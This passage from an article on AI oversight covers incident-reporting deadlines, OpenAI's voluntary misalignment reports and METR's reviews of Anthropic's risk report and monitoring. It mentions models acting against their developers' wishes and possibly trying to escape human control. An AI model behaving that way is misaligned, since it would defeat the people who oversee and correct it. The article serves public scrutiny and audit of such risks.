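| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits |
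| White House commitments | December 31, 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors; voluntary |

Deadlines for reporting incidents help only when an event counts as one, and California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has promised to publish some cases voluntarily. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, came with six reports on unexpected or worrying behavior over the previous six months. Other companies can learn from these reports, but OpenAI chooses which cases qualify, so the number of reports doesn't show how often its models misbehave.

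Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made the commitments to the White House. They have to hire auditors by the end of December, a month before the government's minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the auditors will start work without those standards to audit against.

### What outsiders can check

METR's recent work at Anthropic gives some idea of what those auditors will be able to find out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's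 internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor or director who read only the public version would have missed this.

Anthropic has since let METR see more. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that it cannot veto what they publish. But it can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic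 removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster.

That is a believable reason, and METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Still, readers have to take METR's word for much of its reasoning. Anthropic's directors don't have to, because they can ask for the full version and for where METR and the company's own researchers interpreted the evidence differently.

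In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders are ready to audit AI companies. She points out that the companies don't make standardized claims about risk that could be clearly confirmed or refuted, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If she is right, an auditor who signs a statement that risk is low will be giving an opinion.

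Auditors can already verify simpler things without a theory of AI risk. They could count how many severe alerts OpenAI had in a quarter, how many of those its staff resolved within 30 minutes, and how many of the rest led to a pause. They could pick 50 dismissed alerts and look for the written reasons, or choose a serious problem from the engineers' records and trace how far up the company it was reported. Directors could ask for these results now, without waiting for Illinois to require audits in 2028.
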